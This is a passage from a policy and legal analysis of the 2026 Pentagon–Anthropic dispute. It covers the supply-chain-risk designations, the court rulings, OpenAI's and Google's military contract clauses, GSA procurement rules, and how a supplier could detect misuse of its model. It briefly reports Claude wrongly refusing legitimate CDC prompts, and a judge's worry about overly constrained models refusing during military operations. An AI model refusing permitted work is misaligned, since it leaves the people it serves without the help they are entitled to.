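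A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model has few ways to find out other than asking. The Pentagon treated a question as evidence of disloyalty, which would discourage any supplier from asking.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

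Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems on security grounds. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that they couldn't do without it.

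On 26 February, Anthropic refused to grant the access the Pentagon wanted. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant that access. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred every military contractor, even a caterer on an army base, from using Claude for any purpose.

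Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying largely on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban, and American newspapers reported that its forces were using Claude to help analyse intelligence and select targets. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military has confirmed using such tools, with humans making the final decisions, but its public confirmation did not single out Claude. Using Claude during the phase-out didn't break Trump's order. The reported use counts against the claim that Anthropic might sabotage a military operation, but less so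 against the milder claim that the Pentagon shouldn't depend on Anthropic in the long run.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had made the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the first designation in March, along with the two orders of 27 February, and on 27 August ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

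The first statute, from 2010, is about adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, and reasoned that a company does not commit such an attack by openly insisting on a contract term, even stubbornly.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't, because a model installed on Pentagon systems is a fixed copy that the company can't reach. The government then stopped pressing that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it, and that many other software suppliers could hide something in an update.

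Congress also required Hegseth to explain to its committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but in his letters he merely asserted that none was available. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before the ban. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from dealing with the company.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed to Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance" and to Michael's statement that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else,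 so even a complete victory in her court couldn't make the government accept the two limits.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

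| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without intending harm. Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and won't do, and a model that refuses a task denies the user that function. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

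The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it can't reach an installed model, saying that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" and will soon need newer versions, which Anthropic also trains. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority didn't require Hegseth to examine every contractor's every use of Claude before breaking completely with the company. It also held that any error in failing to warn Anthropic was harmless, because the company had since had a chance to object and had failed to change Hegseth's mind.

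This is a real form of dependence. A fighter jet works the same way from one day to the next, but a customer that wants the best AI must keep accepting new models whose behavior the supplier has shaped. Testing helps, but nobody can test a model on every order it might receive in a war.

But this argument applies to every AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and none can fully explain what its models will do. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the difference was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But if "manipulate" covers ordinary safety training, the statute's definition does little to limit whom a defence secretary can designate, and the decision depends mostly on the secretary's own judgement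 about whom to trust.

Judge Karen Henderson made much the same objection in her dissent. The law lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as requiring intentional subversion and deceit. She concluded that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

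### Refusal or criticism

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. The timing of the ban can't settle this, because Anthropic rejected the term and publicly criticised it on the same day.

Hegseth's threat of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation, since he made it before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. The government then stopped the housing finance agency from using Anthropic's software and denounced the company's ideology online. These actions support Lin's explanation, because a buyer that merely disliked a supplier's terms would not have needed to take them.

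Both courts could be right, because they reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's ban, Hegseth's attempted boycott and the first designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the 2010 statute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed pro-government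 rulings. While the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

### What the refusal changed

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to supply AI technology for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

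Replacing Anthropic took time and effort, however. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners had to switch models to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. The government also soon wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company showed officials Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. A company with a better product than its rivals evidently keeps some bargaining power, even with a government that has called it a threat.

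Anthropic risked far more than the agreement itself. It estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while it could have earned $200 million from the Pentagon over two years. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the ban. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already suspended the penalties. Whatever the final cost, Anthropic refused after Hegseth had spelled out most of the threat, so its refusal was a costly signal that it meant what it said about the two limits.

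Employees at rival companies took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the same two uses, and some later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. These protests achieved less than the one at Google in 2018, which ended the company's work on Project Maven. OpenAI revised its agreement within days of the criticism, but it and Google still supplied the Pentagon.

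Many people sympathised too, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians supported Anthropic in court, while the docket lists far fewer briefs for the government. This is some evidence of how lawyers and campaigners reacted, but little evidence of what most voters thought.

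According to some later accounts, the government also forced Anthropic to disable its new models. This appears to refer to the June export controls, which led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those controls were unrelated to the wording of Pentagon contracts, but they showed that the government has other ways to interrupt an AI company's business.

### Would a state ever tolerate a private veto?

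The analyst Ben Thompson thought that Anthropic should have expected this. He argued that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. In his view, a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons should expect similar treatment.

This prediction was fairly accurate. The government did try to cripple a company that wouldn't yield. But it had accepted the company's limits for well over a year, kept negotiating after the ban and then returned to the company for Mythos. It also left the technology in private hands. Congress made nuclear materials government property after the Second World War, but in 2026 the Pentagon signed contracts with more companies. So far the government has objected to a supplier's conditions, not to private ownership of the technology.

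Even an accurate prediction wouldn't show that the government was right. Someone can correctly predict that a government will censor newspapers in wartime without thinking that it should. Thompson's argument also needs a reason to think the government was right, and the best candidate is accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no such power over Amodei. Thayer (2026) adds a practical reason in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which backs Trump's policies. Thayer argues that the armed forces can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

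This argument is persuasive when a supplier can intervene during an operation. Soldiers shouldn't have to call a company in the middle of a battle, and Michael claimed that Anthropic had proposed something like that in December, when it discussed exceptions to its limits. The argument is much less persuasive against a company that states its terms beforehand and offers to leave if the customer dislikes them. Such a company hasn't vetoed an operation, because the military can carry it out with another product. The difference is smaller if nobody else sells anything as good, or if the military already depends on the model and would need months to replace it.

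### May a seller refuse?

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply stop buying from the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The legal dispute was over whether the government could also stop others from doing so.

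Freedom of contract is a good reason not to punish a company for saying no, but it protects whatever choice the company makes. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, and many people who admired Anthropic's refusal were appalled by his. Anyone who defends the right to refuse has to accept that suppliers will sometimes use it badly. Governments also limit that right, as the United States does with the Defense Production Act.

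The argument also does little for the people the limits were meant to protect. Someone who fears surveillance gains little from Anthropic's freedom to refuse if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a company that agrees.

### Should Congress decide?

Gantt and the Chatham House commentary both argue that neither Amodei nor Hegseth should settle such questions in a contract. A statute banning mass surveillance with AI would bind every agency, whichever supplier it used, and a company couldn't waive it to win a larger order. Legislators would also have to defend it in public. Of the three arguments, the one for a statute is the strongest, because it addresses both the complaint about unelected executives and the fear of an unchecked military.

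The argument for leaving these limits to Congress is weaker as a forecast that Congress will act. Congress had not enacted either of Anthropic's two limits when Hegseth made his demand, and legislators often leave such matters to the executive, especially during a war. Until they act, a company still has to decide what to sell. Accepting "any lawful use" isn't neutral, since it lets the Pentagon use any gaps in the law in the meantime.

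Deferring to Congress doesn't clearly favour the Pentagon in this case either. Congress wrote both supply chain statutes, and the judges disagreed about how much power it had meant to give. It also told defence secretaries to explain themselves to its committees before using the first statute, and Lin found that Hegseth hadn't done this properly. Amodei has asked for laws on AI, and a company can refuse a use today while supporting a law that would make its refusal unnecessary.

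### What one refusal could achieve

The Pentagon wanted new terms. AI companies have similarly rewritten their own promises when they became inconvenient, but the Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic withheld it. Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon used Claude for either forbidden purpose while the limits were in force, so the dispute didn't test whether it would secretly break its word.

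That kept Anthropic from permitting those uses of its own model, but it couldn't keep the Pentagon from using another company's model for them. It isn't certain that the Pentagon will do so, and the new suppliers may have limits of their own. We also can't tell from one case how the Pentagon would have responded if Google and OpenAI had refused too, as the open letter asked. With fewer good alternatives, it might have compromised or used the Defense Production Act.

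Even if every leading company had refused, the Pentagon could have run an open-weight model on its own computers. The best of these are only months behind the closed models, so a united refusal might have done no more than delay the Pentagon a little and leave it with a somewhat worse model.

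## What the contract clauses bind a government to do

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and says its agreement protects both limits Anthropic refused to drop. It adds a third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main clause, published on 28 February, and an amendment of 2 March. Most of the original clause forbids only what the law or the Pentagon's policies already forbid. The amendment probably goes further, at least on personal data the government buys.

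### The clause of 28 February

The clause in OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Each use must also fit "applicable law", the Pentagon's "operational requirements" and established protocols for safety and oversight. The Pentagon already had to obey the law, and it decides its own operational requirements and writes most of its own protocols, so these conditions give OpenAI little to enforce.

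The Pentagon also agrees not to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the ban doesn't apply. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, found no act of Congress specifically about autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government says "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon and kind of warfare, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

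Although the ban adds no new forbidden uses, it may give OpenAI grounds to object if the defence ministry ignores its own directive. A supplier normally has no right to complain about that, but under this contract it may also be a breach.

OpenAI also points out that it supplies its models only through the cloud, and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre could steer a weapon remotely, as human pilots already steer drones.

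The original surveillance clause requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several named laws and orders. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but the Pentagon could argue that almost any limit, such as a supervisor's approval, makes monitoring constrained. The named laws also leave large gaps. According to Astral Codex Ten, agencies may keep Americans' messages that they pick up while looking for foreigners' messages, and may then search them for a particular American. They may also analyse in bulk much of the data they buy from companies, which is the gap that worried Amodei.

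### The amendment of 2 March

The amendment provides that the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring them, even with personal data bought from companies. Since agencies can legally buy much of that data, the second sentence seems to forbid something the law allows.

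But the amendment opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that this phrase could either limit the ban or reinforce it. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours the first reading, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what the law requires. A good argument against that reading is that if the amendment banned only illegal surveillance, the sentence about bought data would have almost no effect, and courts prefer to read a contract so that every term has some effect.

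The word "intentionally" may be a bigger problem. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of 200 foreign suspects, each of whom has been in touch with 50 different Americans. The results would cover 10,000 Americans, but the Pentagon could say it intended to track only the foreigners. Tillipman suggests two remedies that the published text lacks: a definition of surveillance that includes foreseeable by-products like these, or a procedure that the Pentagon must follow when they appear.

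According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This assurance could matter more than the wording of the ban, because these agencies do much of the surveillance that people worry about. But OpenAI published no contract language for it.

### Explicit bans and Google's reported terms

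Anthropic reportedly wanted the contract to state its two limits as outright prohibitions that the company would keep the power to enforce. An outright ban applies even to uses the law permits, and it doesn't change when the Pentagon rewrites a directive. The parties can still dispute what the ban means, such as how much surveillance counts as "mass". A company with an explicit ban can also lack the technical means to stop a forbidden use, as the 2025 arrangement with Anthropic showed.

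OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did, because OpenAI runs the safety stack and has security-cleared staff involved. That may be true even though its contractual wording is weaker, but it leaves open whether cloud access would let OpenAI notice a breach.

Google's terms for classified work are known only from the press. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to allow use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly states that the system is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Lawyers usually write "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty, and "should not" is closer to a recommendation.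 The wording also lets the Pentagon argue that its human oversight is appropriate and that it has therefore met the condition.

| Terms | Do they forbid anything the law allows? | What if the Pentagon changes its own policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The bans Anthropic sought | Yes | The bans stay the same |
| OpenAI's clause of 28 February | Hardly anything | The limit on weapons probably changes too |
| OpenAI's amendment of 2 March | Probably, on bought data | The limit probably stays the same |
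| Google's reported terms | Perhaps, if "should not" creates a duty | "Appropriate" oversight could come to mean less |

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Companies choose which clauses to publish, so outsiders have had to sue for the rest. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Many pages are heavily redacted. Only OpenAI's documents include a contract for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others in September.

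An expanded version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. The company says the document containing it was an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when OpenAI objected.

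The records don't show whether OpenAI is right. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Whether or not OpenAI is right, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. If it is right, the episode shows that a supplier can get the Pentagon to drop a term. If it is wrong, the company promised a model that rarely refuses and three weeks later advertised its "full discretion" over its safety stack.

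That fits Hegseth's January memo, in which he told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman asks what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use. The contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it controls the stack, and it is unclear from the published clauses which would prevail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope depends on OpenAI's bargaining power, which would shrink if a rival offered an equally good model with fewer limits.

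### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the US government, considered going further. Its March 2026 draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose, and would have banned those systems from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) warned that this ban would affect filters and other guardrails that the law doesn't require.

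Suppliers objected, and GSA removed both terms in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the June licence covered only the work defined in each contract and the features the supplier sells commercially. An agency would therefore have bought roughly the same product as other customers, including its refusals. The final clause took effect on 19 October. Neither lawyers' summaries nor press coverage of the final version mentions the bar on refusals, so it does not seem to have come back.

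The final clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause mainly protects government data, so it would override a supplier's policy of training its models on customers' prompts. A usage policy that forbids surveillance conflicts with the clause only if the clause entitles the agency to that use. The "any lawful" licence in the March version would have done so, but without it the override threatens usage policies much less.

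Officials can still put pressure on a supplier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend use of a model at any time and may test it for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, a rule that could help preserve them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), thought the final wording left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a supplier, but much less than the drafts had.

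### Whether a contract can freeze today's law

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to today's standards even if the rules change. This would be valuable because the Pentagon could otherwise loosen the contract by editing a directive.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published contract wording doesn't freeze the law. They begin with supervening illegality, the doctrine that a later law can make a valid contract unenforceable. In 1871 an American railway settled an injury claim by giving a couple named Mottley free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railway stopped honouring theirs, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled for the railway. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when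 the Pentagon uses the system.

They are probably right about the meaning of "lawful", but the Mottleys' case is weak support for it. The 1906 law forbade what the railway had promised to do. The fear about AI is that a later law or directive will allow more surveillance. The Pentagon could obey such a law and still keep its promise by not doing everything the law allowed. The Mottleys' case does not prevent a customer from accepting a limit stricter than the law.

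Howard and Versweyveld's second authority is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During a 1980s banking crisis, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. The buyers could count a failed bank's shortfall as an asset called goodwill, which helped them meet minimum capital requirements. Congress largely abolished this treatment in 1989. Two of the three banks in the case then fell short of the requirements, and regulators seized them. The contracts had required the banks to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld point out that the Supreme Court took this to include future statutes. OpenAI's phrase "applicable law" is very similar.

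However, the government lost *Winstar*. The justices held, seven to two, that it had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter's lead opinion read the promise as one to bear the cost if the rules changed. Congress could still change them, but the government had to pay the banks if it did. Howard and Versweyveld mention damages only briefly, but damages are the main lesson of the case for anyone drafting an AI contract. A clause can't stop Congress from passing a law, but clear wording can make the government liable if it then abandons the old standard.

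Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government doesn't owe damages if something it does as a lawmaker for everyone happens to interfere with one of its contracts. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the Army shut a building contractor out of an airfield while troops were deploying, and in *Conner Bros. v. Geren* (2008) an appeals court refused to make it pay for the delay. In *Winstar*, Souter rejected the defence because the 1989 law was aimed largely at the government's own contracts. The defence might cover a general wartime law on surveillance, but probably not a directive rewritten to get around AI suppliers' limits.

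The contract's wording therefore determines which version of the law applies. Lawyers who want to apply the law as it stood at signing can write a freezing clause, which says so expressly. Such clauses appear mostly in international investment agreements. The experts whom Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in an American government contract, and OpenAI has published none.

Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote in reply that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing. If the Pentagon understood the words the same way, a court should normally enforce that shared meaning. But one side's private intention isn't enough, and the Pentagon's understanding is not public.

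The text cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which gives OpenAI one good argument. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of current policy, but it also contains the word "must", so a court could decide that the parties had adopted the 2023 version. Even then, the Pentagon would have to test autonomous systems but would not have to keep a human in control of them. The years attached to the surveillance laws help OpenAI less because they are part of the laws' names, as in the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress has amended many times.

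### Why the government is not an ordinary party

If a company misuses something it has licensed, the owner can often get a court order to stop it, but if the US government does so, the contractor can generally get only money. Under ordinary federal contracts, the contractor must also keep working during the dispute. The government can order changes to the work, and it can end the contract whenever it chooses (termination for convenience). It then pays for work already done, but usually not for the profit the contractor expected to make later.

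Many of these rules serve a reasonable purpose. An army can't let a supplier stop delivering ammunition during a battle because of a dispute over an invoice. But the rules assume that money can remedy the harm afterwards, which is rarely true of surveillance or an attack on the wrong target.

The AI deals may follow even looser rules. The Pentagon's July 2025 award to Anthropic was an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress allows for prototypes and which avoids most procurement regulations. As Tillipman explains, these agreements lack the statutory dispute procedure that ordinary federal contracts have, so a company has only the procedures and rights it negotiated. That could benefit a supplier with good lawyers and a strong bargaining position. OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days, and Altman later admitted that it was "rushed". OpenAI hasn't said what type of agreement it signed.

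A company may also have no direct contract with the government for a particular use. The military uses Claude partly through Palantir's software, so some of the limits on that use may be in an agreement between Anthropic and Palantir. If an officer ignored one of those limits, Anthropic's claim might be against Palantir rather than the Pentagon.

OpenAI points out that it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman replies that termination stops future use of the technology but does nothing about a use that has already happened. It also ends every permitted use along with the forbidden one, so a company will hesitate to terminate over a single breach. And the government might not let the company leave. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would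 use "government powers" to keep it until it had a replacement.

Damages would often be tiny in any case, because a court bases them on how much the breach cost the party that is suing. The savings banks after *Winstar* could prove large losses, and in 1999 a trial court awarded one of them, Glendale Federal, about $909 million. The award fell to $381 million after an appeal, and the case did not end until 2004, fifteen years after Congress had changed the law. An AI company whose model the Pentagon misused might have lost nothing, because the Pentagon would have paid the company as usual.

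### A disputed use, from day one to year two

Suppose a military unit uses a model on a classified network to sort purchased phone-location records and pick out Americans who attended several protests. The model's supplier has a contract with terms like OpenAI's amended ones and, by luck, finds out the same day.

On day one the company can object and cite the ban on tracking Americans with bought data. The Pentagon might reply that it was looking for foreign agents among the protesters, so it wasn't intentionally watching Americans. The unit already has its list of names, but if the company runs the safety stack, it can block further requests of this kind, which is the only step likely to stop the use immediately. The Pentagon could then call the block a breach of "all lawful purposes" or designate the company a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" would make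 that designation easier. The company can't go to the newspapers because the use is classified, but cleared employees could take the matter to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

By month three, a company with an ordinary federal contract could have filed a formal claim. The contracting officer, a Pentagon official, would decide it first, and has 60 days to rule on a large claim or say when a ruling will come. The company would generally have to keep supplying the model in the meantime. A company with an other transaction agreement might get only a meeting with a more senior official. The list has probably grown by now unless the company has blocked the requests, in which case the Pentagon may have ended the contract for convenience and moved the work to a rival's model.

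In year two the company might be before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Secrecy could end the case there. When a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft depended on military secrets, the Supreme Court ruled in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that judges should leave both sides where they were before they sued. If the case went ahead and the company won, it would be compensated only for losses it could prove, and there might be none. The court would not order the Pentagon to delete the list, and the people on it would get no share of the award because they were never parties to the contract.

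## Whether a breach could be detected

A military unit that used a model to list protesters would be very unlikely to tell the model's supplier. The supplier's chances of finding out on its own depend mostly on where the model runs.

### What a supplier can see

On the supplier's own cloud, every prompt passes through computers the supplier controls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard Anthropic's first challenge to the ban, found that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes stop it. The supplier can also search its records afterwards, unless it has agreed not to keep any.

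The Pentagon accessed Claude through other companies' platforms. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything. A government inspector with access to the scores might still find them useful.

When a customer runs its own copy of a model, such as one with downloadable open weights, the developer cannot see how the customer uses it, and the customer decides whether to keep records.

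| Where the model runs | What the supplier sees | When it could notice a breach | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Prompts and answers | During the request, or later from records | The customer's auditors |
| A classified network, through a contractor | Nothing, in Claude's case | When someone tells it | Government inspectors, perhaps the contractor |
| The customer's own computers | Nothing | When someone tells it | Anyone the customer lets in |

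An honest customer will usually complain if a model refuses a legitimate task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. A customer breaking its contract has no reason to report a refusal.

### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines

OpenAI says its cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon, in which it runs its own classifiers, will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". If this works as described, it improves on the Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic, because OpenAI could notice a forbidden request and block it the same day.

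But OpenAI hasn't said whether its staff can read the prompts that the classifiers flag, how long the records are kept or how many cleared people examine them. The word "independently" also overstates OpenAI's freedom to check on the government, which decides who gets a security clearance and can take it away. If OpenAI did find a breach, it probably couldn't publish the evidence. It might therefore be able to satisfy itself that the Pentagon is keeping its word, but everyone else would have to trust OpenAI.

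Amodei doubted that even OpenAI would learn much. In an internal memo quoted by the technology site The Decoder, he guessed that such technical safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He was writing about a rival on the day it took over the work his company had lost, but his reasons are stronger than his estimate. A model lacks the information to determine whether a human will review its answer, whether the data it is analysing describes Americans or foreigners, or whether the customer obtained that data with consent.

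### Why a prompt may not reveal its purpose

Suppose an analyst gives a model a table of phone locations and asks which phones were near a certain building in Detroit on three dates. A monitor can guess that most of the phones belong to Americans, but it can't tell whether the analyst is looking for a kidnapper, a foreign spy or protest organisers, because the request would be the same in each case.

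Whether a ban on autonomous weapons has been breached depends on what happens after the model produces its output. If the model ranks a list of targets, an officer might study each one for an hour, approve them all with a click or never look at them. Records of what the officer did would be in the weapon's control system, which the model's supplier may never see.

Monitoring works better when the content itself is dangerous. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is alarming whoever sends it, although a defensive laboratory may have a good reason to ask. So a supplier that reads every prompt could catch work on chemical weapons fairly well and still miss breaches of the two limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

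One remedy is to require users to record the reason for each request, and have inspectors check a sample of those reasons against the case files. The US Justice Department already does something similar with the FBI's searches for Americans in a database of foreign intelligence. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, some of them for people arrested at protests in 2020. The reviewers had complete records of what agents had typed, but could not tell which searches were improper until they asked for the reasons. The public learned of the searches nearly three years after the protests.

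### How many checks it takes

Inspectors can't investigate every request, but they don't need to. Suppose a share *f* of a customer's requests break the rules and an inspector checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a permitted request, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of requests break the rules, 100 checks will find a breach 63% of the time, and about 300 checks will do so 95% of the time. The total number of requests hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million requests as on a hundred thousand.

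The first hundred checks a year provide most of the deterrence. In the earlier example of a government that loses 1 a year if caught, with δ at 0.9, certain detection deterred any breach worth up to 9. A hundred checks a year would deter breaches worth up to 5.7, and three hundred would raise that limit only to 8.6.

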